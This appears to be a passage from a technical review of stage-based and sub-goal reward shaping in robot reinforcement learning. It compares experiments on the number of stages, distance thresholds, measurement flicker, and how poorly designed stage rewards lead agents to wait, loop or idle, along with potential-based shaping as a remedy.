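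One stage can be enough for other tasks. Mu and colleagues learned a one-stage reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and reused it after making the joints of the front leg harder to move. New agents trained with it did about as well as those trained with the hand-written reward, while those trained with the sparse reward failed. This result is useful because running has no obvious sub-goals. But a run counted as successful if the runner collected more than 4,800 points of the hand-written reward, so the experiment still depended on the formula that a learned reward is supposed to replace.

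### Two stages with demonstrations

López Escoriza and colleagues varied the number of stages in two of their hardest tasks. In Stack Cube, the arm grabs cube A, holds it above cube B and stacks it on B. In Peg Insertion, it grabs a peg, aligns it with a hole and inserts it. They trained DEMO3 with one, two and three stages and with a dense reward, using five random seeds and up to 200,000 steps. DEMO3 learned fastest with the dense reward and almost as fast with two stages.

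DEMO3 was tested under much easier conditions than DrS. It normally uses 25 demonstrations for stacking and 100 for the peg task, both before and during practice. It also keeps updating its reward as the agent learns and never passes that reward to a new agent. The one-stage DrS reward succeeded under a similar arrangement on the training objects, so the two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest.

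The published learning curves average the two tasks, so they could hide a difference; perhaps stacking needs only two stages while the peg task benefits from three. López Escoriza and colleagues also don't specify which intermediate sub-goal the two-stage version keeps. In DrS, that choice made a small difference even with the same number of stages.

The same kind of task can have different numbers of stages. DEMO3 uses three stages for pick-and-place in ManiSkill, two in Meta-World and one in Robosuite, based on the nature of each task and the usual length of its demonstrations. It did well in all three simulators, but the robots, the objects and the number of demonstrations also differ, so the success rates cannot isolate the effect of the stages.

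### From no sub-goals to 52

Yin and colleagues ran the widest test, with the vision-language-action model GR00T-N1.5 on their 16 kitchen tasks. They trained a separate policy for each of eight settings. These ranged from rewarding only final success to rewarding an average of 52 sub-goals per task. At each level, a language model split the existing sub-goals into finer ones and kept the old ones.

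One task is to put chicken and a vegetable in a bowl and then put the bowl in the fridge. At the lowest level above zero, the robot gets a sub-goal reward only for putting the chicken in the bowl. The next level adds sub-goals for the vegetable and the fridge. The level that averages five sub-goals per task also counts grasping each of the three items, which gives this task six. At the finest level, each of those six is split into 10 or 11 checks. Some test whether the gripper has come within progressively smaller distances of the object, touched it, closed its fingers or lifted it.

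The table gives success rates in percent. Its last column shows the total sub-goal reward for a robot that works at the speed of the demonstrations.

| Sub-goals per task | Shortest 3 tasks | Middle 5 tasks | Longest 8 tasks | All 16 tasks | Total sub-goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3 | 52.3 | 25.1 | 40.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 45.9 | 0.3 |
| 2.4 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 37.6 | 49.1 | 0.7 |
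| 5 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 37.3 | 50.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 61.0 | 57.9 | 34.1 | 46.6 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 61.9 | 56.2 | 29.9 | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| 29 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 | 8.7 |
| 52 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 26.9 | 37.6 | 15.6 |

The first sub-goal brings the largest gain, 5.7 points. The peak is fairly flat. Results with 2.4 and 5 sub-goals differ by 1.3 points, while repeated evaluations of the same policy vary by about one point. Results could vary more between training runs, and each setting appears to have had only one run, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

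Every setting from 1 to 29 sub-goals did better than rewarding final success alone. With 52 sub-goals, the overall success rate fell below that baseline, but only because of the shorter tasks. On the eight longest tasks, the success rate was about the same with 52 sub-goals as with none (26.9% against 25.1%). But compared with five sub-goals, using 52 lowered the success rate by a relative 28% on those long tasks and 18% on the three shortest.

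### Too much reward, too early

Adding sub-goals in this experiment also adds reward. Yin and colleagues kept the payment rule for each sub-goal fixed throughout, so a sub-goal completed at the demonstrations' pace pays 0.3 whether the task has 5 of them or 52. Final success always pays 2.0. The totals are

5 × 0.3 = 1.5

52 × 0.3 = 15.6.

With five sub-goals, final success is therefore the largest single part of the reward, at 57% of the total. With 52, it is 11%. A robot that fails after completing all but the last sub-goal gets 34% of the full reward in the first case and 87% in the second. (These sums ignore discounting, and a faster robot earns more per sub-goal.)

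To test whether the total sub-goal reward matters, Yin and colleagues capped how much of it an attempt could earn in the setting with 14 sub-goals per task. They kept the same sub-goals in the same order. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, recovering 3.6 of the 6.3 points lost since the peak.

The results for β, the constant that scales each sub-goal's reward, also suggest that the total reward matters. With 2.4 sub-goals per task, a β of 2.0 brings the total to about 2.4, and its success rate of 46.5% almost matches that of ten sub-goals with a total of 3.0. But the total does not explain everything. A β of 0.2, which reduces the total to 0.24, did no better than having no sub-goals, while a single sub-goal with a total of 0.3 reached 45.9%. A reward of 0.1 per sub-goal may be too small to have much effect.

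The other cause is timing. The finest checks reward a robot for being near an object or touching it, which Yin and colleagues would normally reject as weak evidence of progress. To isolate the effect of timing, they kept the number and order of the 80 sub-goals in the five-per-task setting but made 78 of the checks pass earlier, by about 50 simulator steps on average. The reward for picking up a straw, for example, came partway through the grasping motion instead of when the gripper held the straw. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. An early check can pass even if the grasp then fails, so the robot has less incentive to complete the movement.

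Neither test used 52 sub-goals, so the much larger fall at that number remains partly unexplained. The 3.0 and 3.6 points come from different settings, so they can't simply be added.

Many stage rewards divide by the number of stages so that the total doesn't grow as stages are added. The STDR formula, k/K + p/K, never exceeds 1 however large K is. *Grana* (2026) describes a robot reward that similarly measures progress as the fraction of sub-tasks completed. In its example, a robot drops a screw with six of nine sub-tasks complete. Progress stays at 6/9 while the robot picks up the wrong tool and puts it back, and reaches 7/9 only once the screw is in. Splitting a sub-task further would make each part worth less and leave the maximum unchanged. It would not fix the timing of the reward, because stages that reward mere proximity still do so at K = 52.

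More sub-goals helped a language model whose reward was divided among them. In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 geometry problems and rewarded it for the fraction of intermediate results it got right. When they hid some of the sub-goals at random, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell steadily as they hid more, from 37.0% with all the sub-goals to 33.5% with only the final answer. On one test of general reasoning, however, hiding 30% worked best. This is only indirect evidence about robots, because each sub-goal came from a formally checked proof and was a real step in the solution. The training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of answers, so a larger total reward would probably have mattered less there.

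### Why the three experiments differ

A stage covers a different amount of work in each experiment. Storing the leftovers takes three pick-and-place movements, one each for the chicken, the vegetable and the bowl. For this task, the setting with an average of 2.4 sub-goals has one sub-goal per movement, the setting with five has two (the grasp and the placement), and the setting with 52 has about 20. The DrS versions that worked have two or three stages per movement, if full success counts as a stage. The best settings in DrS and StructRL therefore have similar numbers of stages per movement, and neither DrS nor DEMO3 has a setting comparable to the one with 52 sub-goals.

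Results for small numbers of stages still conflict. One sub-goal per movement was almost the best setting in StructRL, while a single stage failed in DrS. The table shows the differences between the experiments that probably matter most.

| | DrS | DEMO3 | StructRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pick-and-place | Stacking a cube, inserting a peg | 16 kitchen tasks |
| Number tested | 1 to 3 stages | 1 to 3 stages | 0 to 52 sub-goals |
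| Agent at the start | Untrained | Has copied demonstrations | Pretrained, has copied demonstrations |
| Guidance between sub-goals | Learned reward, fixed | Learned reward, still updating | None |
| What else changes with the number | Reward for success, number of discriminators | Reward for success, number of discriminators | Total reward, timing and type of sub-goal |

GR00T-N1.5 already completed 38.6% of its kitchen tasks before reinforcement learning, so it could often get from one sub-goal to the next without help. A new DrS agent starts with no skills and depends entirely on a reward learned with a different agent and different objects.

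An experiment in *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Agents were trained on 75 simulated tasks without demonstrations or pretraining, with three random seeds for each task. The average success rate was 8.8% with a reward for final success alone and only 11.8% with a reward for each sub-task. Sub-task rewards raised the success rate on Meta-World from 7.5% to 16.5%, but lowered it on ManiSkill from 3.2% to 0.8% and on tasks with cloth, rope or liquids from 37.2% to 7.3%.

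Zhang and colleagues' method adds a dense reward inside each step. Its success rate was 49.0% when a vision-language model judged from images whether a step was complete, and 58.8% when simulator tests did. The method also gives the policy the number of the current step. In a test on some of the tasks, removing this number lowered success from 67.8% to 46.9%. Part of the benefit of dividing a task into steps can therefore come from telling the agent which step it is on, which a reward alone does not do.

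Some evidence from outside reward design also suggests that very fine divisions work poorly for manipulation. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents generate a chain of one, two or five sub-goals to guide their actions. The number of sub-goals mattered more than the distance between them in manipulation, while the reverse was true in navigation. The paper suggests that in manipulation a detailed chain leaves too little freedom for precise control. These sub-goals guide the policy without adding reward, so the growing total reward in StructRL cannot be the cause here.

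Mu and colleagues describe DrS as robust to different stage configurations. Their evidence supports this for two or three stages in pick-and-place, if slower learning with two is acceptable, but not for one stage. They did not try more than three. In StructRL, success barely changed between about 2.4 and 5 sub-goals per kitchen task. Rewarding each grasp and each placement would fall within both ranges.

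### Where should the sub-goals go?

By the earlier calculation, a new sub-goal helps most when it divides the hardest part of the task. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) tested the placement of sub-goals more directly by comparing sub-goals chosen by people with random ones.

Ten people, half of them computer-science graduate students, marked two sub-goals in each of two navigation tasks. In one task, the agent crosses four rooms joined by hallways. In the other, it steers a ball around obstacles. Five other people, who were not computer scientists, explained in writing how they would teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. All five gave the same two sub-goals, first reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the box and then grasping it.

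The agents received potential-based shaping with

Φ = η × (number of sub-goals reached so far),

where η sets the size of the reward. The table shows how long they took to reach a given standard, so lower numbers are better. An epoch is a round of training that covers many attempts.

| | Four rooms | Ball | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Route of 50 steps | Route of 1,000 steps | 60% success |
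| Sub-goals chosen by people | 35.9 episodes | 63.7 episodes | 75.1 epochs |
| Random sub-goals | 37.7 episodes | 72.4 episodes | 175 epochs |
| No sub-goals | 53.9 episodes | 101 episodes | 110 epochs |
| Random states that lie on a best route | About 65% | About 20% | None |

In the two navigation tasks, random sub-goals were almost as good as human ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Okudo and Yamada suggest that this is because many random positions in these tasks happen to lie on a good route. In pick-and-place, a random state of the robot arm specifies the position of the gripper and the box, among other things, and is very unlikely to be useful. The agent reached 60% success significantly sooner with human sub-goals than with random ones. Its final success rate was on average 73% with human sub-goals, 63% with none and 53% with random ones, although the difference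 between the last two was not significant.

The advantage of human sub-goals over none is less certain for the arm, because results varied widely between the few training runs. In the four-room task, the 18-episode improvement over no sub-goals was not statistically significant either, but the test may have been too conservative because it included a fourth method whose results varied enormously.

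That fourth method used the same human sub-goals but gave them a potential only while the agent was in the sub-goal state. In the four-room task, it needed 376 episodes to reach the 50-step standard, about ten times as many as the cumulative version. It was slower because, under the shaping formula, entering the state adds γη to the reward and leaving it subtracts η, so the agent loses slightly more than it gained as soon as it moves on. With the cumulative count, the agent keeps the potential it gained. Good sub-goals can therefore fail because of how the reward uses them.

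The size of the reward, η, also needed tuning. In both navigation tasks, the best η was one-hundredth of the final reward for reaching the goal (0.01 when the final reward was 1, and 100 when it was 10,000). In the four-room task, η = 1 made learning worse. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but does not guarantee that the agent learns it quickly. One-hundredth is not a general rule, since the reward for each sub-goal in StructRL was about 15% of the final reward at the demonstrations' pace.

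*STARE-VLA* (2025) tests individual stages by fine-tuning a vision-language-action model with the stage-based training signal switched off for one part of a task at a time. The tasks were stacking cubes and standing a peg upright. Removing the signal for reaching or grasping caused only a moderate drop in success, because the robot could often correct itself later. Removing it for the final placement or for setting the peg upright reduced success by more than 20%.

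In the DrS experiment, the new agents started untrained and did slightly better without the grasp test than without the placement test, even though an agent can't practise placing an object until it can pick one up. The learned reward may still have guided them to the grasp, because the discriminator for the merged stage could give higher scores to states in which the gripper held the object.

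## How much do the distance thresholds matter?

A sub-goal such as "the object is at the goal" doesn't specify how close the object has to be. Mu and colleagues varied this distance in pick-and-place, loosening the placement limit from 2.5 cm to 5 cm and then to 10 cm. New agents learned about equally efficiently with all three limits.

Mu and colleagues loosened the limits only in the stage indicator, so the task itself did not become easier. Full success still required the object to be within 2.5 cm of the goal with everything at rest, and earned the highest reward, 3 per step. An object at rest 8 cm from the goal passes the loosest placement test but stays at stage 2, where the learned reward is at most 2.33. If the success test had changed too, agents could have earned the full reward with the object 10 cm from the goal, and the success rates would have measured a different task.

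### What a looser test changes

The positions that pass the placement test fill a sphere around the goal. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so the three limits give volumes in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64. If the object were equally likely to be anywhere in a 30 cm cube around the goal, it would pass the test 0.2%, 1.9% and 15.5% of the time under the three limits.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage of a loose limit, because the agent needs to pass through the sphere only once in an attempt. If the arm carries the object in a straight line in a random direction, the chance of hitting the sphere depends on its cross-section, and the chances are in a ratio of about 1:4:16.

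A looser test also leaves more work for the next stage. The table shows this for an object that starts 30 cm from its goal. The last column is based on ManiSkill's goal heights of 0 to 30 cm.

| Placement limit | Volume of the sphere | Distance before the test passes | Distance left to the success limit | Goals whose test the arm can pass by sliding the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 65 cm³ | 27.5 cm | 0 cm | 1 in 12 |
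| 5 cm | 524 cm³ | 25 cm | 2.5 cm | 1 in 6 |
| 10 cm | 4,189 cm³ | 20 cm | 7.5 cm | 1 in 3 |

Even with a 10 cm threshold, most of the carrying happens before the test passes. In Zhai and colleagues' measure, the longest gap between sub-goals determines the learning time, so loosening the threshold should help slightly until it reaches about 16 cm. The measure ignores the extra precision needed near the goal, but it makes the result at 10 cm less surprising.

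The last column shows a less obvious problem. Because passing a later test counts as passing the earlier ones, an object that slides to within 10 cm of its goal counts as grasped. For a third of the goals, the agent could therefore reach stage 2 without picking up the object, and would have to learn to grasp it during the final stage.

Under this rule, if the limit is so tight that the object almost never passes before full success, the placement test adds nothing. The agent gets a higher stage number for the grasp and then has only a sparse reward for the rest of the task. This is close to the two-stage version in DrS, which had no placement test and still trained new agents, though more slowly. If the limit is so loose that the object already passes at the start, while it is on the table, every attempt begins at stage 2 and the grasp no longer raises the stage number. Only full success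 raises it, as in the one-stage version, which failed on new objects.

The stage discriminators probably soften both effects between these extremes. The stage 1 discriminator can reward the arm for bringing the object closer before it passes a tight limit, and the stage 2 discriminator can guide the arm over the distance that remains after a loose one. This is an inference, because Mu and colleagues did not repeat the threshold test with the semi-sparse reward alone.

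Mu and colleagues varied one threshold in one task family, over a fourfold range. They did not try limits below 2.5 cm, noisy sensors, or other values for the remaining cut-offs: the faucet's turning speed of 0.01 rad/s, the contact force in the grasp test, and the 90% of the joint's range that faucets and doors must reach. A designer could lower the 90% figure for the stage indicator and keep it for the success test, much as they did with placement.

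### Thresholds in other tasks

*Relay Hindsight Experience Replay* (2022) found clearer limits for a different threshold. In its method, a reaching policy helps guide the gripper to an object before the agent learns to move it. The experiments varied how close the gripper had to come to finish the reaching stage. For a 2.5 cm object, limits of 3 cm and 5 cm both led to fast learning, while 0 and 12 cm did worse. At 12 cm, the gripper was too far away to have much effect on the object. This threshold controls exploration rather than reward, but the result suggests checking that an agent that has just met a threshold can start the next part of the task.

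*Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) points out that many different states can satisfy the same distance test, and that the next goal may be unreachable from some of them. For example, a gripper can be close enough to a handle to pass the test but turned the wrong way to grasp it. Loosening the threshold usually allows more such states.

The acceptable range also depends on the task. *Learning from Guided Play* (2023) uses a limit of 3 cm for bringing a block to a target but 2.5 mm for inserting it, because the block can get that close only if it is correctly inserted. A limit of 10 cm, or even 1 cm, could count a block as inserted while it is still outside the hole.

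Designers can check for this kind of error before training. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) measures how often a success test accepts states from unrelated episodes. In a coffee-making task, adding a condition on the robot's hand position, with a 2 cm tolerance, reduced this false-match rate to 4.7%. Tightening the tolerance to 1 cm made nearly every trial fail, and the baseline success rates were 4.7% for coffee and 0.7% for stacking. These tests scored finished attempts, but the same check would work for a stage indicator.

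A tighter limit may not help if the test measures the wrong quantity. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a humanoid robot had to lift one leg, and the test required an average joint error below 0.25 rad. One attempt passed even though the lifting hip missed its target by 59° (1.03 rad). The miss lasted about 30% of the motion and the test averaged over ten joints, so the miss added only 1.03 × 0.3/10 ≈ 0.03 rad to the average. A separate limit for the hip would catch the mistake much more easily.

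Thresholds can need tuning even when a stepped reward works well. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) trained agents to adjust a particle accelerator at CERN. The reward divided the beam error into several bands and gave the agent a fixed penalty at each step, with smaller penalties for bands with lower error. Agents learned faster with this reward than with comparable continuous ones, but the researchers had to choose the number of thresholds, their positions and the reward for each band by experiment.

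### When the success test changes too

*Prepare to Turn* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the condition for reaching a goal, which DrS had kept fixed. Its four-legged robot was trained to run through a sequence of goals, each with a position and a heading. In the standard version, the robot had to come within 0.1 m and 5° of each goal. Another version allowed an error of 0.5 m and ignored the heading. The team trained each version separately with three random seeds and tested it on four courses.

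With the looser condition, the robot cut corners and turned towards the next goal earlier. Its average time was 14–21% shorter on every simulated course, with failed attempts counted at the full time limit. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. Cutting the corner is safe for a robot passing through a wide doorway, but not for one that has to stop at a charging point.

You et al. also found that a single pair of limits needed careful tuning in existing methods that train a robot to reach one goal. If the limits were too tight, the robot could stop near a goal without being counted as reaching it. If they were too loose, they encouraged fast, risky turns. They therefore added a second test that allows errors of 0.5 m and 60°, but only when the robot is almost stationary. This accepts a robot that has stopped slightly short without accepting one that moves past at the same distance.

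### Starting loose and tightening later

A designer can also start with a loose tolerance and tighten it as the agent improves. The theory in Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, helps to explain why this might work. In their model, an agent learns to finish each attempt at a target, and the reward fades smoothly with distance. If the agent's average endpoint starts at a large distance d from the target, the learning time contains the factor

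exp(d²/(2w²)),

where w is the effective width of the target and grows with both the width of the reward and the agent's random exploration. When d is four times w, this factor is about 3,000. Doubling w reduces it to about 7, although other terms in the formula offset part of the gain. When Vastola and Rajan instead adjusted exploration during training to keep hits likely, learning time grew with the cube of the distance, which is much slower than exponential growth.

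Earlier experiments support starting with a loose tolerance. In *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents learned reaching tasks more efficiently when the tolerances gradually became stricter than when they came in random order. *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity* (2020) trained a simulated human arm with a target that started 60 cm wide and changed size according to the recent success rate. The researchers had found it very difficult to set a suitable schedule for the target's size in advance.

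Newer work on robot hands uses similar schedules but does not isolate the effect of tightening the tolerances. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a hand to move objects into given positions and orientations. Their goal schedule tightened the tolerances, moved the goals farther apart and required the hand to hold each pose for longer. In tests with a knife, agents reached an average of 1.33 goals per episode over three runs with this schedule alone, and 1.87 with no schedule. Adding the goal schedule to one that gradually reduced friction raised the result only from 2.14 to 2.27. A schedule that includes tighter tolerances can therefore be worse than none, though the farther goals or longer holds may have caused the loss here.

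Tolerance affects a trained agent's success rate less than the volume calculation suggests. On the real hand, Chuang and colleagues' policy reached 95.2% of 1,200 goals within 2 cm and 0.4 rad, and 75.6% within half those limits. Halving both limits shrinks the set of acceptable poses by a factor of 64, or 32 for objects whose rotation about their own axis does not matter. An untrained agent that relies on chance would lose nearly all its successes, but a trained one loses fewer because it aims for the middle of the target.

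Loose tolerances can also hide differences between training methods. In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) compared exploration methods for a simulated robot hand. At a fixed tolerance of 6 cm and 50°, their method reached an average of 10.6 goals in a row, against 7.9 for standard exploration. They then continued one run of each while tightening the tolerance towards 1 cm and 8°. The gap widened to 14.1 against 4.9, although a single run per method is weak evidence. The DrS comparison avoids hiding differences in this way because Mu and colleagues measured final success with the same 2.5 cm limit throughout.

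### Flicker near a threshold

A yes/no test can switch repeatedly when a measurement stays close to its threshold. Suppose the arm holds an object motionless 2.4 cm from the goal, and a camera measures the distance with a typical error of 0.5 cm (one standard deviation). About 42% of the readings will be above the 2.5 cm threshold, so the placement test will often fail even though nothing has moved. If the success test uses the same readings, camera error alone will make a semi-sparse reward jump between 3 and 1. Real changes in movement can also cause switching. The faucet test measures speed, so the task drops back to stage 0 if the handle pauses halfway.

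Noise could cause a further problem in DrS, which labels each attempt with the highest stage it reaches. If a stage test wrongly passed on 1% of steps, about 40% of 50-step attempts would contain at least one false pass. DrS would then give the discriminator failed attempts as positive examples. Requiring three passes in a row would reduce the share of attempts with a false pass to about 1 in 20,000 if the errors were independent. It would help much less if errors occurred in a row, for instance because the gripper blocked the camera for several steps.

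Chuang and colleagues use a more forgiving version of this remedy. A counter rises by one for each step within the tolerances and falls by one for each step outside them, and the goal is complete when the counter reaches a set value. A brief slip delays completion without erasing all the progress.

Another remedy, *hysteresis*, uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving a stage. The placement test could start to pass at 2.5 cm and fail again only above 3.5 cm. In the camera example, only about 1.4% of readings would then switch the placement test off. *VLS* (2026) uses two thresholds to prevent a robot from switching back and forth between stages. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) applied hysteresis to two control problems in which standard learning algorithms failed. In one, measurement noise could make a vehicle near a boundary misjudge which side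 it was on. Both methods use hysteresis for control, not to calculate a training reward, so they are only indirect evidence that it would help stage rewards. Hysteresis also makes the stage depend on the past. An object 3 cm from the goal could be in either stage, so the agent may need the stage number as an input to predict its reward.

A designer can eliminate flicker by never letting the stage number fall, but a false pass then has lasting effects. Zhang and colleagues measured this by adding random errors to the step checks in their Meta-World tasks. Agents succeeded 94.0% of the time with no errors, 66.0% when the checks rejected 30% of completed steps, and 21.8% when the checks accepted 30% of incomplete steps. After a false rejection, the agent can still pass when it is next checked, but a false acceptance moves it on to a step it is not ready for. So if the stage number cannot fall,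 a threshold that is slightly too tight is probably safer than one that is slightly too loose.

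## When do stage rewards teach the wrong behaviour?

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when every stage test is accurate. It learns to collect as much reward as possible over an attempt, and some ways of rewarding stages give it more for leaving the task unfinished than for finishing it.

### Waiting instead of finishing

Suppose the arm has carried the object to its goal and could complete the task on the next step by coming to rest. It is at stage 2, so the semi-sparse reward pays 2 at every step for as long as the arm keeps moving slightly. With γ = 0.8, doing this forever is worth

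2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10.

Whether the agent does better by finishing depends on how success pays.

| Payment rule | Waiting at stage 2 forever | Finishing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Success pays 3 once and ends the episode | 10 | 3 |
| Success pays 3 at every step | 10 | 15 |
| Success pays 11 once and ends the episode | 10 | 11 |
| All payments are 3 lower, and success ends the episode | −5 | 0 |

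Under the first rule, the best policy never finishes. A time limit hardly changes this, since 50 steps of waiting are already worth more than 9.99. The agent also usually has no information about the limit. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, explains that the last state before the time limit is not a true end state. Learning algorithms therefore often value it as if the attempt had continued.

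The third rule works only if the final reward exceeds k/(1 − γ) for an agent waiting at stage k. That value is 10 here but would be 200 with the more common γ of 0.99.

The fourth rule is to penalise waiting. Yin and colleagues did this when they turned Robometer's progress scores into rewards. Until the robot succeeded, it received a scaled version of its score minus 1, which is never positive, so it could not gain by prolonging an attempt. But this rule is dangerous if failure also ends the episode. An agent stuck at stage 0 would receive −3 at every step, for a total of −15, and could avoid most of that penalty by failing on purpose.

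Mu and colleagues argue that their reward always encourages success because success gives the highest reward. That holds if the agent keeps receiving this reward after it succeeds, but not if it receives 3 once and the episode ends. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* allows both. By default an episode ends at success or failure, but the user can have it run to the time limit. This is the current version, and Mu and colleagues used ManiSkill2, so it doesn't show how their episodes ended. Their agents did learn to finish, which would be surprising if episodes ended at success, because the learned reward can reach 2.33 per step at stage 2 and an agent could collect more by staying there. It is still worth checking the setting before reusing the released rewards.

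Even when the agent keeps receiving reward after success, a stage reward can make it too cautious. Suppose an attempt to finish succeeds with probability q and otherwise knocks the object out of reach for good. Trying has an expected return of 15q and waiting has a return of 10, so the agent should try only if q is above 2/3. At stage 8 of a nine-stage task, q would have to be above 8/9. Under a sparse reward, the agent should try whenever q is above zero. This excess caution matters most early in training, when most attempts at a delicate final step will fail.

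### Paying an agent to stay where it is

The Pacman experiment shows a similar problem in practice. With a reward of 1 per pellet and 10 for winning, the agent won 98.4% of its games after 2,500 training episodes. Zhai and colleagues trained another agent with the same rewards plus 1 for every move it survived, and that agent won 12.9% of its games.

Surviving ten moves gave the agent as much reward as winning. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost usually caught it eventually. Its win rate was still rising, from 2.2% after 1,500 episodes to 7.7% after 2,000, so slower learning may explain part of the gap, but the result is still bad for a project with a fixed training budget.

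In Zhai and colleagues' Example 4.5, an agent moves through a small maze where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and entering a sub-goal square gives 100 each time. Bumping into a wall from that square counts as entering it again. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever gives a discounted return of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the greedy agent never leaves, no matter how many rounds of value iteration are run.

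Even if the goal were only one step away, leaving the sub-goal would be worthwhile only if its reward were less than 1. Zhai and colleagues recommend small rewards for any state an agent can revisit. They cite the rewards OpenAI used for the video game Dota 2. The reward was 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower. The reward for gaining gold, which a player does throughout the game, was only 0.006.

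### Taking a longer route to collect more sub-goals

One-time completion rewards remove the incentive to stay put, but they can still lead the agent to choose a route with more sub-goals over the shortest one.

Zhai and colleagues tested this in a grid with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The agent received a reward of 2 for picking up a key and 2 for opening a door. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The table shows the average number of steps that 100 trained agents took for each of two goal rewards.

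| Reward at the goal | After 150 episodes | After 1,550 episodes | After 3,150 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 12.2 |

Discounting explains the difference. With γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 10 is worth 3.14 at the start if it is 12 steps away and 0.89 if it is 24 steps away. Taking the short route gains 2.25 by arriving sooner, but the long route has about 8 more in rewards for keys and doors, before discounting. With a goal reward of 1,000, arriving sooner is worth 225, far more than all the sub-goal rewards together.

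The larger reward did not make the task harder to learn at first. After 50 episodes, 71 of the 100 agents given the larger reward reached the goal, compared with 64 given the smaller one. But most agents given the larger reward needed well over 750 episodes to switch to the short route. Sub-goal rewards helped the agents find a working solution quickly but delayed or prevented the best one. This is a reasonable trade if a slow solution is good enough.

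### Idling after the easy sub-goals

Yin and colleagues report that in some StructRL attempts, the robot collected sub-goal rewards and then stayed idle until time ran out. StructRL gives the reward for each sub-goal only once, so the robot gained nothing by waiting.

This can't have the same cause as waiting at stage 2, because idling earns no reward and finishing the task earns a reward of 2. More likely, the policy had learned the early sub-goals but had rarely completed the next one, so it had little experience to favour one action over another.

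StructRL reduces the reward for completing a sub-goal slowly, but this does not penalise a robot that stops for good, which keeps all the reward it has already received. The reduction also weakens the incentive to resume after a long pause, since a sub-goal that takes ten times as long as in the demonstrations earns a reward of only 0.055. Yin and colleagues say that the speed adjustment discourages delay but does not eliminate idling.

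A small penalty for every step would reduce the reward for idling. But it would give the robot no information about what to do next, so a robot that idles because it lacks a skill might keep idling despite the penalty.

### Closing an empty box

An agent can also complete the right steps in the wrong order. In the lunch-box task, suppose each of the four sub-goals gives a reward of 0.3. If the rewards don't depend on order, a robot that opens the box and closes it again receives 0.6, half the sub-goal total, without touching the food.

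StructRL prevents this because adding the food is a prerequisite for closing the box, so a robot that closes the box without adding the food gets only the 0.3 for opening it. It can still earn the reward for closing if it later reopens the box, adds the food and closes the box again.

But StructRL records that a sub-goal has been reached without checking whether it still holds. If the robot adds the chicken, knocks it out while adding the apple and then closes the box, it earns the rewards for all four sub-goals and misses only the reward for final success. Requiring every prerequisite to remain true wouldn't work, because closing the box undoes "open box", so a designer would need to mark which conditions must last.

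Enforcing prerequisites raised the success rate on LIBERO-Long by only 0.5 points, even less than on the kitchen tasks. This may be because the policies had already learned the usual order from demonstrations, so an untrained agent might need the rule more.

### Stage rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a more general remedy, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer keeps the reward for success and adds

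F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at every step, where the *potential* Φ is a number for each state. The stage number can serve as the potential. With γ = 0.8, this gives:

| Step | Calculation | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at stage 2 | 0.8 × 2 − 2 | −0.4 |
| Move from stage 1 to stage 2 | 0.8 × 2 − 1 | 0.6 |
| Fall from stage 2 to stage 1 | 0.8 × 1 − 2 | −1.2 |
| Move from stage 4 to stage 5 | 0.8 × 5 − 4 | 0 |

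At every stage, advancing to the next one earns γ more than staying, so the agent has a reason to advance even in the last row. There, moving on from stage 4 earns 0, while staying earns −0.8.

The added rewards don't change which policy is best, because they cancel out over an attempt. For the first three steps, their discounted sum is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

The potentials in the middle each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving only the first and last terms however long the attempt is. The last term goes to zero through discounting if the attempt never ends, and is zero if it does end because the designer sets the end state's potential to zero. The sum is therefore −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started.

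Suppose the arm is again at stage 2 and success earns a reward of 1. Waiting forever is worth −0.4/(1 − 0.8) = −2. Finishing at once is worth 0.8 × 0 − 2 = −2, plus 1 for success, or −1 in total. Finishing is therefore better by 1, the same margin as under the sparse reward alone.

Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose a failure ends the episode while the potential is still 2. Failing would then reduce the agent's return by only 0.4, while waiting would reduce it by 2, so an agent that can't yet finish the task would learn to fail quickly. If a time limit ends the episode instead, the last state should keep its potential, because the attempt could have continued.

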